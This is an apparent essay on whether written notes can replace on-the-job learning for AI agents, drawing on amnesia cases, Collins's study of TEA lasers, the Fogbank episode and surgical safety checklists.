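JC was 20 when an aneurysm burst in his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Ten years later he was coping with many of his problems by using an elaborate system of memory aids, which he was still refining. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how the system developed. JC co-wrote the paper, which draws on notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept over the ten years.

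JC, his aunt and his psychologist all kept notes, which matters because improving a set of notes takes more than reading it. Someone has to notice that a reminder came too late to be useful, remember that the same thing happened last month, and change the arrangement. JC could record each failure, but his aunt and his psychologist could also remember the failures, including ones nobody had thought worth writing down. Ten years later, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from his records and how much from their memories. An AI agent often has similar help from a user who remembers last week's mistakes and can rewrite the instruction file.

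### Patients who needed a keeper

Neither case is typical. Henry Molaison, the most famous person with amnesia, known in the research as H.M., lost the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in a 1953 operation for epilepsy. His intelligence stayed above average. A popular article, *Henry Molaison gave the world new insight into the brain*, says he wrote notes about whether his parents were alive, and sometimes grieved again when he read them. Other people still did much of his remembering. According to *Who Was H.M.?* (Corkin, 2013), his family, and later the staff of his nursing home, kept track of what he had eaten, which medicines he needed and whether he was due for a shower.

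Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist who drew covers for *The New Yorker* before encephalitis destroyed much of her hippocampus, carries a schedule everywhere. She consults it several times an hour, ticks things off and adds new ones. When someone asks what she will be doing tomorrow, she replies, "I have to check my schedule." She uses her notes about as well as Otto uses his, but she still cannot live independently. Lemonick describes her wavering between going to dinner and attending to her dying mother. She could list both on her schedule, but she would still have to judge which mattered more.

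Johnson's amnesia is deeper than Angie's, and unlike Angie, who knew exactly what was wrong with her, Johnson is unaware of it. She has told Lemonick more than once that her memory is pretty good. This probably matters a lot, because people who think their memory is fine have little reason to open a notebook. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022), a review of treatments for people with strokes and head injuries, calls this a particularly difficult limitation of external aids.

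The review also shows how much training the aids require. One 19-year-old with severe memory problems spent six months learning to use a notebook. He learned what its sections were for, then how to make entries, then how to use it in daily life. Afterwards he needed little day-to-day help and produced more at work, although his memory was as bad as before. The notebook helped only after his brain had learned the habit of using it.

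Electronic aids can do some of this for the patient. NeuroPage was a pager that sent users personal reminders, so they didn't have to remember to look anything up. Barbara Wilson, who also worked with JC, and her colleagues tested it in a randomized trial in 2001, and Gopi and colleagues consider it a success. Phones now do most of what pagers did. A harness that loads a memory file at the start of a session is more like the pager than the notebook. This avoids a problem Khan and Lipizzi found in their agents, which saved notes readily but seldom read them. As with the pager, the recipient still has to act on the reminder.

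Many patients with amnesia need another person's help to use memory aids. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) reviews research on a severe form of amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine, usually in people with alcoholism, and includes six case studies of memory aids. One man benefited from prompt cards and leaflets, but his wife had to keep them up to date. Another used a pocket computer with a calendar and alarms but still needed supervision nine months later to keep the calendar correct. A third learned to use notes and schedules in a 25-week program during which two caregivers accompanied him all day, every day. These uncontrolled studies suggest that the aids helped, but the patients still needed a relative or therapist.

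Korsakoff's syndrome usually impairs planning and judgment too, so these patients had another disadvantage compared with Angie. Wilson (1996), in *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, followed people with memory impairments over a long period and found that age, the severity of the impairment and any additional cognitive problems were important predictors of how they fared. At least two of these factors favoured Angie, who was young when she was injured and highly intelligent afterwards.

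Angie's career in project management refutes the claim that nobody with profound amnesia can hold a skilled job, but it doesn't show that notes are generally enough for people with amnesia. Duff and colleagues present her as unlike the other patients in the literature, and researchers write up such people because they are unusual.

Rarity matters less for AI, though, because a company with one model that can work as Angie did can run thousands of copies of it, however many other models would fail. Critics of the argument for notes therefore need to show that she relied on something a model lacks, not just that she was exceptional.

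### What people with amnesia still learn

She did rely on something of the kind. Anterograde amnesia mostly destroys the ability to learn facts and events but largely spares procedural skill. H.M. got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practicing. *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia* (Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) treats such findings as compelling evidence that people have several kinds of memory.

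The fullest evidence is on Korsakoff's syndrome, and most of it comes from small groups. In one experiment that Oudman and colleagues describe, nine patients had to keep a stylus on a metal target that circled on a turntable 45 times a minute. They learned to do this as well as healthy people. Three patients in a later study still had the skill after a week without practice. In another experiment, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had eight people with amnesia, four of them with Korsakoff's, read mirror-reversed words aloud over three days. They became faster, even on words they had not seen before. Thirteen weeks later they still had the skill, though they had trouble recognizing the words they had practiced on.

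Patients can learn useful chores this way. Sixteen people with Korsakoff's syndrome learned to use a washing machine over eight sessions. Half had guidance that kept them from making mistakes, and half learned by trial and error. Both groups improved equally, but after a month without doing laundry the guided group did better, plausibly because people who cannot remember being corrected have trouble unlearning a mistake they have practiced.

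Skills that people acquire without ordinary memory can be rigid. One patient learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers and used it as fast as healthy people, but he could not state the method or cope with exceptions to it. In a study that Gopi and colleagues discuss, patients learned computer terms from definitions, such as "loop" for a repeated portion of a program. When the experimenters reworded the definitions, the patients needed more hints than people with normal memories. Angie's trouble with detours looks similar. Practice also has limits. In a maze with ten choice points, patients with Korsakoff's cut their time from about 80 seconds to 40 in the first five attempts and then stopped improving, while the healthy participants got faster over the next thirty.

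Even so, all of them retained something from one day to the next that nobody had written down. When a session ends, a model with fixed weights loses everything from it that was not written down.

People who advise brain-injured workers do not expect notes to be enough. AIR's *Managing Memory Problems for Employment After Traumatic Brain Injury (TBI)* (2026) recommends calendars, checklists and labeled folders, all of which an AI agent could have in some form. It also recommends rehearsing the key routines of a job. An agent can rehearse too, but the rehearsal does not help it the next day unless it writes something down.

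The comparison with amnesia is unfair to models in other respects. Barak's model could take in about 1,500 words, while a window of a million tokens holds about 750,000. No patient could read that much before starting work each morning. Many people with profound amnesia also struggle to imagine the future. Kent Cochrane, a Canadian who lost his memory in a motorcycle accident in 1981, was no better at describing what he would be doing in a week than what he had done a week before. When researchers asked H.M. about his plans for the next day, he would say, "Whatever's beneficial." Morris Moscovitch, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Lemonick that the richness of people's imagination correlates strongly with how well they solve everyday problems, such as finding a new job. A language model can easily write a plan for next week, so it does not seem to share this difficulty.

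People with amnesia almost always lose some memories from before their injury, most of all personal memories from the years just before it. The hero of *Memento*, by contrast, recalls his wife's murder in detail. A model loses nothing from its training when a session ends, so in this respect it is more like the film character than like most real patients.

### Fast and slow learning in the brain

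A widely held theory explains the loss of recent memories by proposing that the brain learns at two speeds. The hippocampus can record an event after a single exposure. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes much longer, perhaps years, to absorb what the event has in common with others. Neuroscientists call this slower process consolidation. If an injury destroys the hippocampus, memories that the cortex has not yet absorbed are lost, while older knowledge survives.

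Researchers used to think that a memory no longer depended on the hippocampus once it was consolidated. Moscovitch and others now hold that people always need the hippocampus to relive an event vividly, however long ago it happened. H.M., for example, could talk about family vacations along the Mohawk Trail, but Suzanne Corkin, who had studied him for many years, reviewed her records and concluded that he had no detailed memories of particular occasions. On both views, general knowledge can survive the loss of the hippocampus. Someone may at first remember the lesson in which they heard that Paris is the capital of France, and years later know only the fact.

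If the cortex learned quickly from each new experience, it would risk the same catastrophic forgetting that makes AI companies wary of training models while they are in use. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids this by holding the new experience in the hippocampus while the cortex learns it gradually, mixed with older material.

Some slow learning of facts continues even after severe damage. In 1970, 17 years after his operation, an interviewer asked H.M. about the war in Vietnam. He knew that Americans had gone there to fight, but he could not give a date, and he confused the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh with Chiang Kai-shek. MacKay, Johnson and Hadley (2013) discuss one explanation in *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, that he had heard about the fighting repeatedly on television between 1965 and 1970. They think that repetition cannot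 fully explain what he knew, but H.M. had clearly learned something about an event that began long after he lost his hippocampus.

Other patients have learned much more. A man known in the research as Jon lost about half the volume of each hippocampus through a lack of oxygen around birth. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he attended an ordinary school until he was 18 and has a normal vocabulary and a verbal IQ of 108, although his memory for events is very poor. He finds work difficult and has a job as a gardener's assistant. Kopelman and Morton's *Amnesia in an actor* describes a professional actor who did very badly on his first attempt to learn passages from unfamiliar plays, but then improved at a normal rate with each attempt.

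A notebook partly replaces the fast learning these people have lost, which is the ability to keep a fact after meeting it once. Their brains can still do some slow learning, so a patient with good notes has some of both. For a model in use, the context window and notes are a very good substitute for fast learning, but nothing replaces slow learning. If the model answered questions about a new war every day for five years, its weights would hold no more about the war than when it started, whereas H.M. learned a little from television. A company can add information about the war to its next model's training data, but it is less likely to include the fact that a particular supplier puts the date in the wrong box.

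## Skills that written instructions failed to pass on

Dwarkesh Patel's best-known argument against notes is about learning the saxophone, which nobody does by reading. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked readers to imagine a teacher who gives each pupil a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the instructions, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice and fails, and the teacher improves the instructions for the one after. In Patel's August 2026 version, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the students write the notes themselves, each after a whole session. He holds that even if the line of students were infinitely long, no notes would enable any of them to play well on the first try.

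He is surely right that a line of students could not learn the saxophone by passing on written notes. Each student arrives unable to play, gets only the notes from earlier students, and leaves before practice can do much good. Playing depends on small adjustments of the lips and breath, which players make by listening to themselves and find hard to describe, so adding students would mostly make the notes longer without improving the playing.

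Patel's saxophone story applies to AI only if much of what people learn in a job is like playing an instrument. He expects this to be true of many skills in many workplaces, but the story is no evidence for it. The students in his story also have to succeed on their first try, whereas a model can practice within a session.

People with amnesia can get better at a physical skill without remembering that they practiced it, so a pupil with H.M.'s injury might well improve from one week to the next. The students in the line can't improve this way, because a different person plays each week.

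### How practice changes a skill

The psychologist Eliot Smith observes that people can often learn a fact from hearing it once but are much less likely to learn a skill that way. Taatgen (2003) summarizes the traditional account of how people learn skills. In 1964 Paul Fitts divided the process into three stages. Learners are slow and make many mistakes in the cognitive stage, pass through an intermediate, associative stage, and are fast and make no errors in the autonomous stage. John Anderson proposed in 1982 that people start with declarative knowledge, or facts they can state, and turn it into procedural knowledge, which they can use without stating it.

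Suppose an instructor teaching a hill start in a manual car tells a learner to press the clutch pedal, select first gear, press the accelerator gently, let the clutch up until it starts to engage, and release the handbrake. In her first lesson, the learner recalls these steps one at a time, and the engine stalls while she is recalling the fourth.

In Anderson's theory, a learner driver who practices forms rules that link a situation directly to an action, such as pressing the accelerator when the car is in gear on a hill. The instruction is built into the rule, so she doesn't have to bring it to mind. Rules that always follow one another then merge, until a green light sets off the whole sequence. A year later she can do it while arguing with a passenger. If her brother asks how she does it, she may have to sit in the car and watch her own feet before she can tell him.

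This part of the theory supports the argument for notes. Practice has made the driver faster and more reliable, but everything in her rules came from the instructor's words. A model with the five steps in its context window is less likely to lose its place than a nervous learner. If it can follow written steps quickly enough, it may not need to turn them into habits.

In Anderson's theory, practice corrects rules as well as speeding them up, so a learner narrows a rule that sometimes fails and comes to rely on one that works. When a learner driver is told to raise the clutch "until it bites", the phrase refers to a sensation she has never had. She finds the biting point by stalling the car several times, and she has to find it again, slightly higher or lower, in every car she borrows. The instructor could have told her only roughly where it was.

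A learner also has to know when she has made a mistake, which is easy when the mistake stops an engine. In his reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. He thought AIs were worse than people at reliably judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered both to be differences of degree. He was discussing training that changes the weights, but poor judgment would also hamper an agent that keeps notes, since it won't know what to write down if it can't tell a good edit from a bad one.

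### Physicists who could not build a laser from the literature

Physicists in the early 1970s were in a position somewhat like that of Patel's imaginary students. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. Such a laser needs an even flow of electricity through the gas, but at higher pressures the current tends to form an arc, like a small lightning bolt. A Canadian defense laboratory avoided this by sending pulses of current across the laser's axis, each too short for an arc to build up. It had a laser working in early 1968, kept it secret for two years, and then announced it as the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser.

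The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of it was standard in laser laboratories. Anyone who had built the simpler of the two main designs before could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried with preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser. Their members visited or telephoned, tried to build a laser, often failed, and then visited or telephoned again. Collins mapped twelve links through which useful information had passed, and four involved someone working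 or studying at another laboratory for a while.

Every laboratory that passed on the technique had first made it work. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built a laser, and both attempts failed. Another British group, which entered the field later, made what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy didn't work, nobody could explain why, and the group gave up.

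The written sources were not enough even for these professional physicists. Existing expertise did help. Collins says the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much of the right expertise it had.

Some of the missing knowledge was simple. In Physics Today's interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes people who tried to build a laser from a circuit diagram. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, and they naturally put it on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode too long. A longer wire has more inductance, which slows changes in the current, so the laser would not work. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how far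 apart they should be.

The written information about the electrodes was misleading. One laboratory supplied the equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a third laboratory had succeeded completely with shapes filed roughly from templates, and an American one with lengths of aluminum banister rail. Collins estimates that conversation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

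The laboratories with working lasers could not have told the others everything, because they did not fully understand the device either. One scientist had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought hardly mattered. He said he could see this only because of his earlier experience.

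Many of the documents in Collins's study were never meant to enable anyone to build the laser. According to Collins, the scientists wrote the early articles to establish that they had been first. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article proves its authors have done something but never contains enough for others to do it. Laboratories that feared competition would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and visitors apparently had to remember what they saw because they could not photograph it. So the study shows that visits worked better than incomplete, sometimes deliberately guarded papers, but not how visits would compare with the best instructions a willing expert could write.

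Collins came across one article that was closer to such instructions. It contained scale drawings, photographs, part numbers, and directions for making a tool to shape the electrodes. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum and to pay someone else to machine them. The outcome was still unknown when Collins published, so the best test of written instructions in his study has no result. But even these very detailed instructions left the laboratory with a question, and the authors' answer changed how it planned to make the electrodes.

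An AI agent that writes notes for its next session has two advantages over these laboratories. It has no rival to hide anything from, and its reader will usually be the same model, so it ought to be able to guess what the reader knows, although *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that models are not yet good at this. But the session that wrote the note has often ended by the time the next one reads it. The next session can then ask the user or search the files, but it can't ask the writer what the note left out.

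### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, planned to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make it. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, whereas the experts in the laser study could still be reached by phone.

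Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The new plant produced purer Fogbank than the old one had, but the warhead needed an impurity that the old process had left in. The original makers had not documented the impurity, tested for it or controlled it. Once NNSA understood the impurity's role, it revised the process to make the new Fogbank as impure as the old.

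In March 2007, NNSA found problems in its final batches, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that anyone starting to produce a complex material from scratch should expect such difficulties. It did admit that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. NNSA was under criticism and had an obvious reason to defend itself, but GAO's auditors also put much of the blame on management. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process, and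 GAO notes that this delay almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. NNSA had also interrupted its experiments on the pilot line because it moved the money to other weapons. Popular accounts that treat Fogbank only as a lost craft omit most of this.

The retired staff might not have been able to explain the impurity either, because they may have depended on it without knowing. If someone had kept perfect records of the old method and followed them on the old equipment, they would probably have reproduced the impurity. The new plant purified its material differently, and the records contained no warning that this would matter.

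NNSA found the answer through experiments and could then write it down for the next team to read. Anyone who can run tests and has a year to do so can therefore recover some missing knowledge without the people who had it. An AI agent with access to the plant might do this as well as people. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both a research center that preserves weapons knowledge and a change in how the laboratory teaches the subject to its staff.

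### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who later turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. His short statement of it was that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and for a given angle of lean the curve has to follow the rule

curvature ∝ 1 ÷ speed²

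so that at twice the speed, the cyclist needs only a quarter of the curvature. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and a child who learned it by heart would still fall off.

Collins had not heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote up his study of lasers. He added the term to the paper after a referee told him that this was what he was describing. He argued that all knowledge is partly tacit, even in pure mathematics. In his later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to why people have not put it into words.

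Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell each other but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the other person needs it. For example, anyone who knew that the capacitor's position mattered could have written "keep this wire short" on the diagram. Better documents can carry almost all such knowledge, so the need for it is no reason in principle to change a model's weights. In practice, someone first has to realize that it is missing. That took an experienced visitor in the case of the transformer's inductance and an investigation in the case of the impurity in Fogbank.

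Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, including the brain. Examples are a cyclist's balance and a saxophonist's control of the reed. Better documents don't help people much with such skills, because nobody can work out the steering angle from a formula before falling over. But Collins regards this as a limit of human bodies. On the Moon, where a bicycle would fall more slowly, a rider might have time to follow the formula. A machine with fast enough sensors and motors can follow it on Earth, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. So it may be possible to program a machine with a skill that people can't learn from written instructions.

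That counts against the saxophone story, but only to a limited extent. Someone had worked out the formula for balancing a bicycle, but nobody has one for when an interview clip is funny. If a language model can judge this, it does so with its weights, and it may be as unable to explain its judgment as the cyclist is to explain balance. If the model's sense of what is funny doesn't fit one podcast's audience, examples in the context window can shift it somewhat, but it is unclear how far.

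Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, writes that Collins sees the brains of people in a society as connected much like the neurons in one brain, with individuals drawing on what the society knows. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through city traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means, which differs from city to city and changes over time. People keep up with these changes by living there. A document can describe the customs of a given year, but a newcomer can't learn from it how to extend them to new cases.

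In the 1974 paper, Collins illustrated this with the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in print, but it may mean different things in different equations, and a capital *X* may have yet another meaning. Anyone who tries to write down all the rules ends up listing every past use of *x*, which, he said, doesn't show how to use it in future.

Language models are an awkward case for this argument. Companies trained them on something like his list, an enormous collection of examples, and the models use *x* correctly in equations nobody has written before. A machine can evidently pick up a good deal of collective knowledge from text. But the models learned because training on the examples changed their weights, not by looking things up in the list, and a model's weights don't change while it is in use. This hardly matters for the customs of mathematicians, which the model learned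 before its release, but it does matter for the customs of a particular office. A model can learn something about those from a few hundred messages in its context window, as a new employee might from reading old emails, but it has to reread them, or a summary of them, every time it starts.

Taber says that Collins classes craft knowledge as collective when laboratories can pass it on only by exchanging staff. That seems too broad a use of "collective", at least for the TEA laser, because the length of a wire and the tolerance of an electrode are facts about equipment that someone could have written down.

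### Whether a trained model is a beginner

Patel's students have never played, but a model is already trained when it starts the job. A defender of notes, such as Amodei, could compare the model to an accomplished musician, who may play a piece quite well the first time they see the score.

The comparison works well for established professions. Bookkeeping, translating contracts and answering routine tax questions have large public literatures, and thousands of people do them in much the same way, so training can cover most of the skill. The laser study gives the comparison some support, because anyone who had built one of the simpler TEA lasers could build a second in days. Collins also says he chose a case unusually favorable to his argument. The field was so new that the scientists could have learned little of its tacit knowledge as students.

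The reply is therefore weakest in new fields. The physicists were already highly skilled, but they could not do what the articles described. A model would face the same difficulty if it had to run a machine its owner designed or use a technique developed last month. The difficulty also affects jobs like that of Patel's video editor, where the general skill is common but the work is judged by the taste of one employer and his audience.

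The argument for notes is also somewhat stronger because so much office work already consists of text. Patel makes an exception for software for this reason, but the same reasoning applies at least to claims processing, checking contracts against a policy, and much customer support. In these jobs workers read and write documents, and the employer can check most of the result by reading it.

Written notes may omit the reasons behind what they record. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Claude Code often undid an improvement he and it had struggled to find, because the session summary did not explain it. This was in software, where notes should work best. Notes are even less adequate when they describe something that isn't text. A site manager writes reports, but much of the manager's skill is in looking at a wall and deciding whether to write anything about it. The TEA laser also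 had a considerable literature, with about thirteen papers a quarter citing the first article, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one by reading.

Another reply is that models can record far more than people bother to. Physicists don't usually note where they put a capacitor, but an agent can save every command, setting and result for almost nothing. This should help a great deal with relational tacit knowledge. It suits jobs where people lose information because they are rushed or bored, such as keeping customer histories, recording how a machine was set up, or handing over a half-finished project. NNSA would have been better off with such an agent in the 1980s than with the few records it kept.

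A large enough log may even contain knowledge that nobody had noticed. If some of the lasers in a log worked and others didn't, a model could compare them and discover that the working ones had short wires. But this is possible only if the lengths varied and someone recorded them. If every old batch of Fogbank contained the impurity, comparing old batches could not have revealed that the warhead needed it, however complete the log was. To learn this, an agent would have had to make a purer batch and see it fail.

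A log is less useful for skills that depend on judgment. An AI agent doing an editor's job could record ten thousand cuts and whether Patel approved each one, and the record would contain information about his taste. But a later session could read only part of the record at a time, and would have to infer his taste again from that part. A human editor who has made ten thousand cuts remembers very few of them, but doesn't need to, because making them has changed how the editor sees the next interview.

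## Surgical checklists and hospital handovers

Surgeons with decades of experience still forget things, such as whether anyone has given the patient an antibiotic, and many hospitals now have them go through a written checklist during every operation. This is more promising evidence for notes than the saxophone or laser examples, because a short document seems to improve work that is already highly skilled. But experience changes surgeons as it changes an editor, and no hospital would try to replace it with a manual. Hospitals also rely on notes every evening, when a doctor going home briefs one who has never met most of the patients.

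### Three pauses in an operation

Surgery adopted checklists from aviation, and *Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) traces their background to a series of air accidents in the 1970s. The best-known surgical checklist draws on guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points in the operation (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009).

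At the first pause, before the anesthetic, at least a nurse and an anesthetist check that the patient has confirmed their name, the operation and the part of the body, and has consented. They also make sure that the site of the cut is marked, that the device measuring oxygen in the blood is working, and that everyone knows about any allergy. They consider whether it will be hard to keep the patient breathing, and whether they are ready for heavy bleeding.

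Just before the first cut, the whole team stops. Everyone gives their name and role, and they again confirm the patient, the procedure and where the cut will be made. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anesthetist raises any concerns about this patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile and the equipment is there. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotic within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

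Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms aloud which procedure the team has recorded, that the counts of needles, sponges and instruments are complete, and that any tissue sample is labeled with the patient's name. The surgeon, nurse and anesthetist then discuss what to watch for during recovery.

These pauses can prevent an operation on the wrong knee, an infection after a late antibiotic, or a sponge left inside the patient. Everyone in the room already knows how to avoid such mistakes. In *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (Harvard Gazette, 2009), Atul Gawande, senior author of the WHO study, said checklists would help surgical teams "do their best work". That fairly describes what a list can do for people who already have the skill.

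The surgical checklist contains very little medicine. It prompts the surgeon to state the critical steps but doesn't list them. Otto's notebook contains the address he needs, whereas most of the checklist consists of prompts for things the team already knows or can find out. Some of the benefit may come from saying these things aloud. If the surgeon expects heavy bleeding and the anesthetist doesn't, the second pause gives the anesthetist a chance to find out before the bleeding starts. Harry Collins would call the surgeon's unshared expectation relational tacit knowledge.

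### Eight hospitals and then a province

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London and Manila and in the rural town of Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11% to 7%. Few patients died, with fewer than 60 deaths before and just over 30 after. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, the fall in the death rate from 0.9% to 0.6% could easily have been due to chance.

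The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% after. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving the injection in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. So the checklist reminded individuals what to do and also led some hospitals to change how they organized the work.

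At one hospital, teams did all six steps in 94% of operations both before and after they adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7%, so more reliable performance of those steps can't explain the drop. The team briefings might explain it, since none of the eight hospitals had held them as standard before, or the cause might have nothing to do with the checklist. The study had no control group, because staff would have carried the new habits from one operating room to another. Haynes and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the checklist from the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know someone is watching.

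Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist because of these results. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes in the three months before adoption and the three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

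The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The study's margin of error ranges from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, which would mean many lives saved across a province, to a very slight rise. It excludes anything close to the halving in the WHO study.

Ontario's patients had less to gain from the checklist, because about 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. But the checklist had no clear effect on riskier operations either. Among emergency patients, the death rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

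A more interesting explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without holding the conversations. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist excerpted an editorial on the study by Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite had also made the checklist compulsory, but its teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell steeply among patients whose teams completed it and did not fall among the rest. That comparison may overstate the checklist's benefit, because teams may be most likely to skip it when a patient is close to death. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale that researchers have since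 developed for rating how teams behave while they go through the list.

Training may also matter. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational program, but the province required no formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, teams in the other studies with effects as large as the WHO's either received extensive training or used a much longer set of checklists covering care from before surgery to discharge. Several Toronto doctors who had helped introduce the checklist disputed the Ontario study's method and conclusions in an article for Longwoods. Two of them had worked on the WHO study, so they knew the checklist well but also had a stake in it.

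Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths across all the operations it covered did not fall. The best result for the checklist may be from Scotland, where researchers compared millions of hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, while patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement. That comparison makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation, but Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety program, so the fall in deaths cannot be attributed to the checklist alone.

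It seems likely that the checklist prevents some deaths when teams use it properly, and that the effect is usually smaller than in the first study. Hospitals where outcomes improved used much the same 19 items as hospitals where outcomes didn't improve, so the text alone does not explain the difference in outcomes.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care units use central lines, thin tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube, and such infections often kill. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported on a project to prevent them in 103 units, nearly all in Michigan. It promoted five practices that American health authorities already recommended:

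- washing hands;
- covering the patient and wearing full protective clothing while inserting the line;
- cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine;
- avoiding the vein in the groin where possible;
- removing lines that the patient no longer needs.

Over a year and a half, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. The project became famous for its checklist of the five practices, but the hospitals did much more. They put all the supplies on one cart. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been including chlorhexidine in their kits. The organizers wrote to chief executives about it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals had it in stock. Each unit received regular reports of its infection rate. Except in emergencies, someone stopped the procedure if a doctor skipped a step.

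Usually a nurse had to stop the doctor, and this was the hard part. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that some doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues, and that nurses did not want their "heads bitten off". Senior doctors therefore asked nurses to challenge them, so that junior doctors would see it was normal. The paper calls it a myth that a "simple checklist" produced the results. Two of its authors had helped to run the project, but the team worked out the explanation afterwards without having observed the wards, so their account of which parts mattered is an informed guess.

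The original study could not settle this. The researchers lacked the resources to observe insertions, so they did not measure how often doctors followed the five practices. Forty-eight of the 103 units supplied no infection figures from before the change, although the results were similar among units with complete figures. The units were also introducing other safety measures around the same time.

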